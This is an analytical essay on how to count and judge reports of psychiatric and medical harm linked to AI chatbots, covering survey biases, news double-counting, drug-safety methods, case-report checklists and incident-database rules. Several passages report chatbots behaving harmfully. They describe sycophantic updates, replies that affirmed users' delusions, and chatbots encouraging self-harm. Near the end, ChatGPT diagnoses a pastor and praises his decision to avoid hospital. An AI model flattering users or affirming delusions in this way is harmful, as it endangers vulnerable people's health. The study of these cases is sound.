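The survey questions suggest a duller explanation. Both forms had a list of harms to tick, and "Isolation" was on both lists. But the form for relatives and friends also had a separate question on whether the person had isolated themselves or stopped engaging in real-world relationships, with answers from "Yes, significantly" to "Not at all". Nobody put that question to the users themselves. Several other differences between the groups have the same problem:

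| What the raters coded | First-hand | Second-hand | How the forms differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | Both had the tick-box, but only the second-hand form had a direct question. |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% | The second-hand form asked whether the person had expressed this belief. The first-hand form asked what the AI had claimed about itself. |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% | Only the first-hand form asked about medical history. |
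| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% | Only the first-hand form asked how the chatbot had responded. |

Some of the gap in isolation is probably real. A wife is well placed to notice that her husband has stopped talking to her, and families may be more likely to write in about the worst cases. The researchers could help settle how much of the gap is real by recounting with only the tick-box that both groups saw. Morrin and colleagues note under a table that the second-hand form didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, but they don't give the same warning about isolation, which they list first among the disparities.

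The paper's overall figure for previous mental illness, 32.4%, is misleading because it combines people who answered a question about their history with people whose relatives were never asked one. It suggests that two-thirds of these people had been well, but 54.7% of those who were asked reported a diagnosis. The 54.7% is therefore the figure to use, rather than the 32.4%, in judging whether chatbots harm previously healthy people.

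The same thing happens with reasons for use. Companionship is the most common reason overall, and the researchers connect this with the high rate of isolation. But that rate depends a lot on the extra question about isolation, which only the first-hand reports answered. In those reports, creative or leisure use was slightly more common than companionship, at 32 people against 30.

### 71 articles about 36 people

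A study of news coverage has a different counting problem, because several articles can describe the same case. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, searched Google News for articles about people who had a psychiatric crisis after using a chatbot. They kept 71 articles and carefully worked out that these described 36 different cases, a step many reviews skip.

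But the percentages in the paper aren't based on the 36 cases. The best-known result is that suicide was the outcome in 35 of 61, or 57.4%. The abstract describes the 61 as "cases with complete severity coding", but there are only 36 cases. The 61 are articles, so a death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times as much as a hospital stay that one newspaper covered.

If the 61 articles cover all 36 cases, and articles about the same person agree on the outcome, the true share of cases that ended in suicide is between 31% and 97%. Besides the 35 articles already counted, one describes a hospital stay followed by a suicide. The other 25 articles describe outcomes other than a completed suicide. They could be about as few as one person or as many as 25, so between 11 and 35 of the 36 cases ended in suicide. Chung and colleagues published their dataset, so someone could work out the actual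 figure.

The breakdown by age needs the same care. Nineteen of 21 articles about minors described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. All ten articles about Character.AI involved minors, and eight reported a suicide, but those eight articles could be about eight different teenagers or the same one. Chung and colleagues say that they studied media reports, not events, and that their percentages can't measure risk without a denominator, but a reader who sees only the abstract could easily miss this.

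Their figures on evidence are more useful, because the article is the right unit to count for that question. Of the 61 articles, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, eight on family testimony, seven on a lawsuit or complaint, and one on police or medical documents. Readers were therefore much more likely to learn what the chatbot wrote than what a doctor found. Only four of the 71 articles offered an alternative explanation for what had happened.

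The logs may also come from fewer than 34 separate sources. Of the 45 articles for which the researchers coded legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. The researchers point out that lawsuits give journalists a ready-made story with transcripts. If a dozen articles quote the same complaint, they all depend on the excerpts one lawyer chose.

### How one person becomes half a dozen sources

Suppose a man called Daniel comes to believe, with ChatGPT's help, that he has solved a famous problem in physics. After he recovers, he and his wife each fill in the Human Line Project's form. He also lets the group send his chat log to researchers, who study it and then interview him. He talks to a newspaper and later sues OpenAI. The lawsuit leads to more newspaper stories, which an incident database records.

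Daniel is invented, but real participants have taken nearly all of these steps. Moore and colleagues got logs from the Human Line Project and also advertised for them through a Bloomberg feature on chatbot delusions. Some of their 19 participants have appeared in prominent news stories, and many also gave interviews to Yang and colleagues. The later studies of who drives a delusion and of how newer models respond used logs from 19 and 18 users respectively, so they are further analyses of a small group and don't add new victims.

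A reader who counts sources could therefore count Daniel once in the press, once in court, twice in Morrin's 185 reports (once from him and once from his wife), and again in two or more papers from Stanford. Nobody outside the Human Line Project could spot this, because the project removes names before it shares anything. Morrin and colleagues removed duplicate responses, but a husband's account and his wife's wouldn't look like duplicates.

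Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when they rely on different people's accounts. Suppose one account in five is badly wrong. If two sources rely on different people's accounts, the chance that both are wrong is 4%, but if both rely on Daniel's, it is still 20%. McBride in New South Wales and Lenz in Hamburg both linked thalidomide to malformed babies, and because they were looking at different babies, each doctor's findings strengthened the other's.

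Reports from different people may not be fully independent if those people have compared notes. In the support group's early days, according to Michigan Public (2026), members spent a lot of time poring over transcripts and learning how language models work. That must have helped many of them, but it could also have taught them a common way to describe what happened, including which of the chatbot's remarks mattered. The first-hand survey form also lists things the AI might have said, such as "I am becoming real or being born", which can help people remember what happened or change what they remember.

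If Daniel's log, his interview and a reporter's inquiries are consistent, his case is more believable, but it is still one case. Better evidence that the problem extends beyond one network comes from records that weren't collected through the support group, such as the Danish and Tennessee psychiatric notes and Anthropic's count of Claude conversations. Those records have weaknesses too, but mostly different ones.

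### Comparing shares of reports

Drug regulators rarely know how many people with a given reaction never reported it, and they often have only a rough idea of how many took the drug. Disproportionality analysis is their partial way around this. It tests whether one kind of harm makes up a larger share of the reports for one product than for others. The calculation starts from a table with four counts:

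| | Reports of this harm | Reports of other harms |
|---|---|---|
| This product | *a* | *b* |
| All other products | *c* | *d* |

The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, divides one share by the other:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

The reporting odds ratio, or ROR, compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (*a* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *c*)

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) and the reporting odds ratio (ROR) both equal 1 when the harm is as prominent in reports about this product as in reports about the rest. In 2001 the British researchers Evans, Waller and Davis proposed treating a result as a signal if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared value is at least 4, a test of whether chance could explain the difference. An ROR usually counts as a signal if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 1.

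Here is an example with invented numbers. A database holds 1,000 reports of harm from chatbots, of which 200 concern a chatbot called A.

| | Delusions | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Delusions make up 30% of the reports about Chatbot A and 10% of the reports about its rivals, so the PRR is 3. The ROR is (60 × 720) ÷ (140 × 80), or about 3.9, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 5.6. Chi-squared is about 53. These results easily meet every test for a signal, and a regulator should look into the reports about Chatbot A.

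But the regulator shouldn't announce that A triples the risk of delusions. If A had as many users as all its rivals combined, there would be *fewer* delusion reports per user for A than for the others, 60 against 80. The PRR compares reports with other reports, and it can change for reasons that have nothing to do with how dangerous A is:

| Invented change | Share of A's reports about delusions | PRR |
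|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 200 | 3.0 |
| The 60 delusion reports turn out to describe 30 people | 30 of 170 | 1.8 |
| 40 of the 60 came in only because of one newspaper story | 20 of 160 | 1.25 |
| A's maker opens its own complaints desk, which diverts 100 reports of other harms | 60 of 100 | 6.0 |

Double counting alone can push a product's PRR over the threshold of 2. In the last row, the PRR doubles although the number of people with delusions is the same.

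When Evans, Waller and Davis tried the method on 15 drugs that were new to the British market, it produced 481 signals. About 70% were side effects that doctors already knew, which is encouraging, because a method that can't find known problems is unlikely to find new ones. Another 13% probably came from the illness being treated. Reports about chatbots would have this problem too. A companion app that attracts lonely people would probably get a high share of reports about depression even if it helped its users.

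### What AI reports lack for this

Disproportionality analysis requires reports of the same harm to be filed under the same name. Drug regulators share a dictionary of medical terms called MedDRA, so reports of hives from Japan and Brazil are coded with the same term. No comparable dictionary is in general use for AI harms. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that the three commonly cited incident collections (the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC) each have their own categories of harm and their own definition of an incident.

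Li and colleagues had to make their own list of harms to sort 499 incidents from two of these collections. The list has 41 kinds of harm, none of which is delusion or psychosis. They coded five deaths and one case of self-harm. Like both collections, they treated each incident as a single event, a definition that poorly fits a delusional spiral lasting three months. They acknowledge that harms that build up over time are unlikely to appear.

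When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, Li and colleagues coded the worst case. In one report, a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they assumed that the decision was wrong and that the owner suffered badly. This is a defensible way to map what could go wrong, but it would make a disproportionality analysis unreliable because vague reports would count as severe ones.

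The method also needs suitable products to compare. In the data that Li and colleagues used, 198 of the 499 incidents involved malicious use, much of it deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video of real people. In that dataset, almost any chatbot would look strongly linked to suicide, because image generators don't hold conversations. Chatbots need to be compared with other chatbots, but ChatGPT accounts for 126 of Morrin's 185 reports, and no other product accounts for more than 15.

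More than half of the Human Line Project's reports involve delusions, presumably because that is what the group is known for. If delusions make up 55% of the reports about other chatbots, then even a chatbot with delusions in every report would have a PRR of only 1.8, which is below the threshold. The ROR doesn't have this ceiling, but it would still compare one set of self-selected people with another.

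Removing duplicates and irrelevant stories can greatly reduce the number of reports. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) studied how often chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in American users, or failed to discourage them. The OECD's monitor gave 77 matches for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and stories that weren't about a particular case, three cases were left, involving four people.

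The AI Incident Database had 12 matches for the same year, and the language model used to count the harm produced an estimate of between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that estimate came from two entries, one about OpenAI's own statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The researchers found six individual cases by inspection. The count for that year could therefore be as low as three or as high as 110,025, depending on the database and the counting rule.

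### Missing reports and borrowed ones

Most people who suffer a side effect never report it. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that had compared the number of reactions reported to drug-safety systems with the number found by better methods. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and 85% in studies of particular serious reactions.

Multiplying the number of reports to correct for under-reporting gives a very uncertain estimate. If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report stands for about 17 reactions. But the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, so 100 reports could stand for anything from about 560 to 5,000 reactions, and a quarter of the studies fell above that range and a quarter below. Multiplying the Human Line Project's 414 cases by 17 would be even worse, because they may include suspected harms that the chatbot didn't cause, and those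 would be multiplied too.

Chatbot harms may go unreported even more often. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), companies can detect many incidents automatically, but some come to light only if the people affected report them. A man who still believes that his chatbot is a goddess sees no harm to report. Someone who has died can't report anything, and their family may never see the chats.

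Publicity increases the number of reports. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine used in New Zealand, changed the tablets' inactive ingredients and appearance but kept the same active ingredient. New Zealand had received 14 reports of side effects from the drug in 30 years, but it received more than 1,400 in the 18 months or so after the change. Researchers who studied the scare found that reports were most common in areas with the heaviest media coverage.

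Some of those patients may have had real trouble with the new tablets, but a roughly 2,000-fold rise in the rate of reports doesn't mean the tablets were doing 2,000 times as much harm. When a company changes a product, reports can surge partly because people hear about the change. Chatbot users also heard a great deal about "AI psychosis" in the summer of 2025, when newspapers began writing about it. A report that follows a news story can still be true. James recognised his own delusion by reading about Allan Brooks, and without the article he might have stayed ill for longer and never been counted.

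Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check press-based incident counts against a better source. California requires companies testing the cars to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these mandatory reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news coverage. The monthly counts were barely correlated (0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The paper also used each source to sort the months into phases, such as a rapid increase in incidents, and the two sets of phases agreed hardly more than they would by chance (kappa of 0.062).

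The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while California had at least one collision every month. The press had written 565 reports about just 75 incidents. Part of the mismatch arises because the database also included events in other states and Teslas with a human supervising, and because minor bumps don't make the news. Still, anyone using the database to judge whether self-driving cars were getting safer would have been close to guessing, and harmful chats are much easier to miss than car crashes.

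### Official warnings about counts

The US Food and Drug Administration warns that a report in its public database of side effects doesn't prove the drug caused the reaction, and that the number of reports can't show how often a reaction occurs. The European Medicines Agency gives a similar warning about its own database. Abraham and colleagues write that AI incident databases can't measure risk either, unless we also know how widely the systems are used and what share of incidents people report.

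Mengesha and colleagues show how a count and a rate can move in opposite directions. They estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose by two-thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to 33%.

These estimates rest on thin evidence. The researchers took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's tests, which used deliberately difficult conversations, so the true share in ordinary use was probably far lower in both years. They also applied OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbots. If safety improved less in real use than in the tests, the rate might not have fallen much. The researchers allowed for some of this uncertainty and put the probability that the problem was easing, meaning that the rate was falling while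 use grew, at 59%. They gave a 10% chance that it was escalating and a 32% chance that the data couldn't support either conclusion.

### What a pile of reports is good for

A single case can't show which of its features are peculiar to one person, but comparing many cases shows which features recur. Across 185 reports, Morrin and colleagues found that delusions were more often grandiose, such as a belief in a special mission or discovery, than persecutory (58 reports to 35). In psychotic illness, persecutory delusions are usually the most common kind. Chatbots' flattery of their users is an obvious possible explanation for the difference.

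Grandiose beliefs outnumbered persecutory ones by much more in second-hand reports than in first-hand reports, though. Among second-hand reports, 41 mentioned grandiose beliefs and 23 persecutory ones. Among first-hand reports, the numbers were 19 and 17. Relatives may find grandiose beliefs more striking than persecutory ones. People who feel persecuted may also be reluctant to give their story to a stranger's website. A clinic could test these ideas by comparing the delusions of new patients who had used chatbots heavily with those of similar patients who hadn't, using the same interview for everyone.

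Reports can also cluster in time, and a cluster can point to a particular version of a product. In early 2008, a children's hospital in Missouri told US health officials that several dialysis patients had suffered sudden allergic-type reactions. Other hospitals had seen similar reactions. Investigators found that the patients had received heparin, a blood thinner, from the same manufacturer, a link they could not have found from a single case. Chemists then discovered a contaminant in the heparin.

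The chatbot reports contain a possible cluster of this kind. In most of the 86 reports that gave a month, the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released an extremely sycophantic update to ChatGPT and let it remember earlier conversations. Morrin and colleagues mention both changes, and add that the cluster may just reflect growing use.

There are other reasons to be careful about blaming the April changes. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the update can't easily explain harm that began in August, though the memory feature stayed. The Human Line Project opened its form in early August, and people are more likely to report recent events. Newspapers also became more interested in the subject over the same months. These reporting effects would produce a bulge in mid-2025 even if the April changes had done nothing.

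Comparing products could separate some of these explanations. News coverage and the opening date of the form would affect users of every chatbot, whereas a change to ChatGPT should mainly affect ChatGPT's users. If harm to people who used Claude, Gemini or Character.AI also began mostly in mid-2025, the April changes would look less important. The present data are too sparse for this comparison because only a few dozen reports are about other products and fewer than half of all reports are dated. The forms also asked which platform people had used but not which model.

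## What medicine requires of a published case, and how chatbot cases compare

Reports of harm often have gaps like those in the Human Line Project's forms when there is no agreed list of what to include. Doctors have had the same problem with case reports and have drawn up lists to address it. In a chatbot case, those lists cover the user's health well but don't cover the chatbot adequately.

### The CARE checklist

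The main list of what a medical case report should contain is CARE, short for "case report". Gagnier, Kienle and colleagues (2013), in *The CARE guidelines*, explain that case reports are often too incomplete to be useful. They cite a study of 1,316 case reports from emergency medicine journals, more than half of which left out information about the main treatment. To develop the list, they interviewed 27 specialists, 18 of whom met in 2012 to draft it. Jeffrey Aronson, who had argued that some anecdotes are definitive, took part in the project.

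The CARE checklist for case reports has 13 items. Four of them (title, keywords, abstract and introduction) help readers find the report and see why it matters. The other nine are patient information, clinical findings, timeline, diagnostic assessment, treatment, follow-up and outcomes, discussion, the patient's perspective, and informed consent.

The timeline is a table or figure with the dates and times of the main events. It lets a reader check quickly whether the suspected cause came before the illness.

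Under diagnostic assessment, authors name the other diagnoses they considered and explain their reasoning, so that a reader who disagrees can see which step to dispute. Shah and Morrin do this well in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, their report on the man who became manic after taking psychedelics. They thought schizophrenia less likely because his mood symptoms were prominent, he had just taken several drugs, and he recovered, with no antipsychotic towards the end.

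The specialists debated at length whether to include the patient's perspective, and decided that authors should seek it whenever possible. In a chatbot case, the patient may be the only person who knows why the chatbot was so convincing. Shah and Morrin's patient wrote that he had come to trust AI as a source after using it reliably at home and at work for several years. His transcript began after he took the drugs, so it couldn't have shown this.

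Riley, Barber and colleagues, in *CARE 2013 Explanations and Elaborations*, add details that matter for suspected harms. A patient's history may need to cover sleep and recreational drug use. Authors who suspect a cause should record the amount and duration of the patient's exposure to it before the illness began. If they think a product did harm, they should also name its manufacturer and brand. For a chatbot, that means reporting at least the hours or messages per day, the company and the model.

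A report can meet all 13 requirements and still blame the wrong cause. The list concerns the quality of the information in a report, and Gagnier and colleagues acknowledge that judging causation remains difficult even when authors follow it.

### What drug safety requires

*Guidelines for Submitting Adverse Event Reports for Publication* (Kelly, Arellano and colleagues, 2007) gives a narrower list for reports of suspected drug reactions. Many of the required details are based on earlier work on causation, including the Naranjo scale, so a report that follows the list should give an assessor much of the information needed to apply the scale. Two international drug-safety societies endorsed the list and urged journals to adopt it.

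Drug regulators will accept much less from someone sending in a report. A valid report needs only four elements:

- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter
- a suspected product
- a suspected reaction.

"Identifiable" means that the report is about a particular person, and initials, an age or a sex can be enough. ICH, the international body that writes common technical rules for medicines, counts patients, lawyers, friends and relatives as possible reporters, as well as doctors. A report is "valid" if it contains enough information for someone to process it, whether or not it is true. Researchers also use the four elements to filter reports. *Stevens–Johnson Syndrome and Toxic Epidermal Necrolysis*, a study of two severe skin reactions in Russia's drug-safety database, excluded reports missing any one of the four.

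Many chatbot reports would pass this test. If a mother gives her name and writes that her 24-year-old son went to hospital with delusions after weeks of talking to Grok, she has supplied all four elements. An anonymous screenshot of an alarming reply, with no sign that anyone was harmed, lacks at least three of them.

The suspected product is the hardest element to identify in a chatbot case, because a name such as "ChatGPT" doesn't specify the model. For vaccines and other biological medicines, regulators also want the batch number, because batches can differ. The nearest equivalents for a chatbot are the model version and the date of the conversation.

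In drug safety, when a published case leaves out the brand, a company that sells the drug should assume the product was its own and handle the report accordingly. This works because different brands contain the same ingredient. But a report about "a chatbot" could concern any of dozens of quite different products, so no company has much reason to investigate it.

### Whether checklists make reports more complete

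The best evidence on whether checklists improve reporting comes from clinical trials. Gagnier and colleagues cite a review of 53 publications covering 16,604 trials. It found more complete reporting in journals that endorsed CONSORT, a similar checklist for trials. Part of the difference may be that careful journals are more likely to endorse a checklist.

There is little direct evidence on whether the CARE checklist improves case reports. Several reviews have used it to grade published reports, but grading doesn't show whether the checklist made them better. *A systematic review of the role of clozapine* graded 12 reports on people with severe borderline personality disorder. On average, the reports met nine of the 13 requirements. All 12 had a satisfactory timeline, but only two had a satisfactory diagnostic assessment and only two gave the patient's perspective. *Osteomyelitis of the jaws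 in patients with pycnodysostosis* split the checklist into 29 smaller items and applied it to 20 reports on a rare bone condition. The best report met 20 of the 29 items, and only one report discussed other possible diagnoses.

These samples are small and come from unrelated fields, but in both, authors usually describe what happened and often leave out why they rejected other explanations. That would be a serious omission in a chatbot case, where lost sleep, drugs or an emerging illness could nearly always explain the harm too.

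EQUATOR Network's *The CARE reporting checklist* includes a rule that authors should explain why they left out any item. Following it would take almost no effort, and readers could then tell whether a patient took no drugs, refused to answer, or was never asked.

### Three chatbot cases compared

The table compares Shah and Morrin's report with two others from the discussion of causation: Aquilina's on the 13-year-old girl with mania, and Palaniyappan and Krishnadas's on the 19-year-old man who called his chatbot Noah. Aquilina's is a conference-style abstract, and Palaniyappan and Krishnadas's is a very short article for clinicians, so neither had much room for detail. "Not stated" means only that the published text lacks the information, which the clinicians may well have had.

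| | Shah and Morrin | Aquilina | Palaniyappan and Krishnadas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and model | ChatGPT-4o | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dates of use | No calendar dates; from after the drug use until he was awaiting detention | No calendar dates; messages began three months before hospital | No calendar dates; heavy use by six weeks into treatment |
| Hours of use | Not stated; "prolonged" | Five hours at night, as the patient recalled | Several hours daily |
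| Share of the log read | One transcript, described as complete; other chats possible | Parents found thousands of messages; share read by clinicians not stated | Not stated |
| Choice of excerpts | Authors chose "demonstrative highlights" | No chatbot messages quoted | No chatbot messages quoted |
| Earlier mental illness | None; no known family history | Anxiety and depressive symptoms with suicidal thoughts; family history of mood disorder | Social anxiety |
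| Drugs and other substances | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, with amounts | Highly caffeinated energy drinks | Not stated |
| Sleep | About five hours over six nights | Total insomnia for a week | Not stated |
| Outcome | Recovery after two hospital stays | Mania cleared in three weeks; later depression and a bipolar diagnosis | Weaker delusions after about three months |
| Consent to publication | Patient supplied the transcript and wrote an account for the report | Not stated | Not stated |

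The three reports describe the patients much more fully than their chatbot use. All three cover earlier illness and outcome, and two cover sleep and substance use. Only one names the chatbot, so readers can't tell whether the girl and the 19-year-old used the same product or two very different ones, or whether the company has since fixed whatever went wrong.

None of them gives a number of messages per day, although two of the patients left a written record that someone could have counted. The girl's figure of five hours a night is her own recollection. It's useful, but it doesn't show whether she did this for three months or mainly in the last week, when she wasn't sleeping anyway.

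Readers of the two shorter reports also have to judge the chatbot from a paraphrase. Aquilina writes that the bot's replies "suggested that she had supernatural powers". That could mean the bot told a child she could control the weather, or that it told her some cultures would consider her gifted. The first would be much worse, and quoting one message would have shown which it was.

The third case gives no information about drugs, which is a more ordinary medical gap. Cannabis use is common among young people with a first episode of psychosis, and it could explain both the symptoms and the poor response to treatment. Following CARE would prompt an author to mention it.

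### What lists written for drugs leave out

Two people who take the same tablet get the same chemical, but a chatbot's replies depend on the user's settings and messages. A chatbot case therefore needs some information that drug checklists have had no reason to include.

**Settings and memory.** Shah and Morrin found nothing in the transcript to show that their patient had asked ChatGPT to be so supportive, but they note that he could have done so in a separate chat they couldn't see. Screenshots of his custom instructions and saved memories, taken before he changed anything, would have helped. Researchers sometimes leave out such information. For example, ChatGPT's export can include messages hidden from the user, and Moore and colleagues excluded these from their analysis.

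**The exchange around each quotation.** When Shah and Morrin's patient asked whether he had created a parallel universe, ChatGPT agreed, but they explain that it agreed only in the sense that he had "shifted your perception so dramatically that reality feels upgraded". That is still a bad answer to give a man in a manic episode, but without the qualification it would look like plain endorsement of a delusion. Their table of quotations gives ChatGPT's words with only a short description of what he had asked. Because the table is arranged by theme, a reader can't use it to see whether the replies got worse over the week.

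**Who chose the excerpts, and how.** The same table has about two dozen quotations, but Shah and Morrin don't give the length of the transcript, so readers can't tell whether these are a large or tiny share of ChatGPT's replies. They do mention in the text that ChatGPT also gave him some sensible advice. A stricter method would be to choose a type of message in advance, such as his questions about his own mental state, and print every reply to messages of that type.

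Eight of the 19 participants in the Moore study sent Word documents or PDFs instead of an account export, and the published table gives no model or dates for any of these eight. A clinician who asks for the account export avoids this problem.

Nobody seems to have published a CARE extension for chatbot harms, although Gagnier and colleagues invited specialists to write extensions for their own fields. The closest equivalents are questions for clinicians to ask. Shah and Morrin suggest asking which models a patient uses, for what purpose, how often, and with what effect on work and relationships. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas suggest asking about hours of daily use, secrecy, and reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. These questions would fill several gaps in the table above, but they are about the patient's habits, and an extension would also have to cover how a report's authors read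 and quoted the log.

### Consent when the author is ill or dead

Gagnier and colleagues consider consent informed once the patient or a relative has read the report and approved its contents. If the patient can't consent and the authors can't find a relative, the authors should ask an institutional committee for permission. When a patient has died, *BMJ Case Reports* requires a relative's permission, according to rules quoted by Riley and colleagues. Without it, a senior person must take responsibility for having tried exhaustively to reach the family and for making the report anonymous enough to protect them.

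*Delivering Trauma-Informed Care in a Hospital Ward for Older Adults With Dementia* reports on four patients. One had died and the next of kin couldn't be reached, so the paper omits more identifying detail from that case than from the others.

Delusions can also distort a patient's decision about whether to allow publication. During his episode, Shah and Morrin's patient thought that his recorded thoughts could bring him fame and money. If a doctor had asked him then for permission to publish the conversation, he might have agreed eagerly and later regretted it. Someone who feels persecuted might refuse and later want to warn others. Doctors can avoid both mistakes by asking again after the patient recovers. Shah and Morrin's patient wrote his account for the report after a period of recovery.

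Relatives are also in a more awkward position with a chat log than with a medical history, because the log may contain complaints about them. A widower might want to publish his wife's conversations to expose the company, or suppress them because of what she wrote about their marriage. One participant in the Moore study died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, and relatives supplied some of the study's logs. A committee with no personal stake could review the family's decision in such cases.

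Consent is also a problem for the people the user wrote about. The 13-year-old's parents can consent for her, but not for the romantic interest she discussed, who was probably a child too. An ordinary case report might mention other people in a phrase such as "a family history of mood disorder", while a chat log can contain their names, their secrets and messages the user pasted in.

### What is lost when researchers remove identities

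Some identifying details are also evidence. Riley and colleagues ask for a timeline, but they also reprint a US list of identifiers to leave out, which includes dates of admission and discharge. For most illnesses, authors can count days instead, so that "3 March" becomes "day 1" and "7 March" becomes "day 5". This keeps the order of events and the time between them, but readers can't compare "day 5" with the date of a chatbot update. A chatbot report therefore needs to give the model version and, if the patient agrees, at least the month.

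Changing names can also distort a case. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that the letters of her surname foretell her mission. If a researcher replaces the surname, the message no longer makes sense, and a reader may think she misunderstood it.

The Human Line Project removed identifiers from the material it sent to teams at Stanford and King's College London, which then handled privacy differently. Moore and colleagues, at Stanford, also used software to replace names, email addresses and phone numbers in the logs with fake ones. They aren't releasing the full logs, but they have published their codes, their software, the language model's labels, short quotations and a summary of what happened to each participant. Some participants have appeared in well-known news stories, so a reader who recognises a distinctive phrase could work out who wrote it.

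Morrin and colleagues, at King's, analysed survey answers but received no contact details. They don't publish the written answers. Other researchers can ask for the coded data, but need approval and a signed agreement.

A leak from King's would therefore expose less. The extra caution also makes sense because nearly half of the reports were about someone other than the writer, and that person may not have known the report existed. But it meant that the King's researchers couldn't verify any diagnosis or write back to ask which model someone had used. The Stanford researchers could compare many of their participants' logs with interviews.

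Neither arrangement lets an outsider check a label against the full text it came from. One solution is supervised access, in which an approved researcher reads the original material on the team's computer and takes away only notes. Moore and colleagues recommend something similar for companies, which would share anonymised data on harms through secure repositories. Future participants could agree to supervised access when they submit their logs. Past participants may have agreed to something narrower, and the King's team could reach them only through the Human Line Project.

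## What AI incident databases require now and what they should require

Most chatbot cases never reach a medical journal. A reader is more likely to find one in a public incident database, in an entry written from news stories or a lawsuit. The AI Incident Database relies on members of the public to send in material and on human editors to turn it into entries. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had received 5,866 submissions by the spring of 2026, mostly news articles, and that 123 named people had sent in 84% of the submissions.

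### The editors' rules

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules, which date from 1 October. Their governing principle is that the database records public allegations of harm or near harm without judging whether each one is true. Each entry summarises one event, so ten articles about one hospital stay should produce one entry. The articles and court filings attached to an entry are the evidence.

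Before creating an entry, an editor asks five questions:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did the AI help to produce the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

Before including a false or offensive chatbot reply in a database, editors look for signs that it affected someone, such as a user relying on it or suffering psychological injury. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a man is about to swallow it when his daughter stops him, that is a near miss. If the chatbot corrects itself first, it usually isn't, because the product's own safeguard worked.

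Atherton and McGregor also rank primary public documents, such as regulators' notices and court filings, above independent journalism, followed by specialised or local reporting. First-hand social media posts come last, for use only when nothing else is available and an editor can preserve or corroborate them. Editors are told to avoid screenshots "with no recoverable provenance" when possible.

This ranking works well for one common kind of incident, a lawyer filing a motion full of citations that an AI invented, because the filing is itself the incident. In a chatbot injury case, a filing proves only that somebody sued, and the chat excerpts in it would get a D on the provenance scale set out earlier. Yet the editors' list puts that filing at the top and a complete account export posted online by a user at the bottom.

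The later parts of the guide address several criticisms a reader might make of the five questions alone. Editors must revise an entry when later reporting undermines it. Researchers shouldn't treat incident counts as safety rates, or assume that a product in 2026 is technically the same as one with that name in 2022. But these are mostly cautions, and an entry has few fields where an editor could act on them. It has a title, a date, a description, an optional note, and lists of the developers, deployers, harmed parties and systems. An editor who knows how a chat log became public, or what else could explain the harm, can record that only in the description or the note.

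### A causal test in a database that doesn't judge

To answer the third question, editors use a but-for test, which asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Doctors struggle with this question even when they have the patient in front of them. Editors are not supposed to decide whether a story is true, but they apparently have to make this harder judgment.

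Atherton and McGregor have acknowledged this difficulty. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), they and three colleagues pointed out that causation depends on what would have happened otherwise, which may be impossible to know. They also conceded that the database's core editing method did not explicitly address this kind of uncertainty.

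The simplest way to reconcile the two rules is to apply the test to the allegation. The editor would assume the account is true and ask whether the chatbot contributed to the harm. That fits the database's definition of an incident as an alleged harm, and the guide's warning that an "implicated" system needn't be solely responsible. But Atherton and McGregor never state this approach, and they also write that AI "must help produce the harmful event", which sounds like it requires a finding rather than an allegation.

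The ambiguity could decide whether a case is included. One editor might exclude the man who became manic after using psychedelic drugs and talking to ChatGPT, because he would probably have become manic anyway. Another might include him because ChatGPT seems to have made the episode worse, so the harm wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. If editors weigh the evidence themselves, they will also tend to exclude reports by careful clinicians, who list other possible causes, and include complaints by lawyers, who have no reason to list them. Adding one sentence to the guide, telling editors to judge cases by what the source alleges, would fix this.

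### Incident 1609, from lawsuit to entry

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, had been unwell since 2022 and felt doctors dismissed his symptoms. He began using ChatGPT in June 2024. According to his lawyers' *Complaint* (2026), he became dizzy at home on 4 June 2025, and four days later he had to stop in the middle of a sermon. An ambulance crew examined him and told him he appeared stable. He went home and spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner.

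ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and gave him a recovery plan. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". Hours before the emergency, it assured him that tenderness in his groin was nothing dangerous. On 13 July he called 911, and hospital staff found massive blood clots in both lungs.

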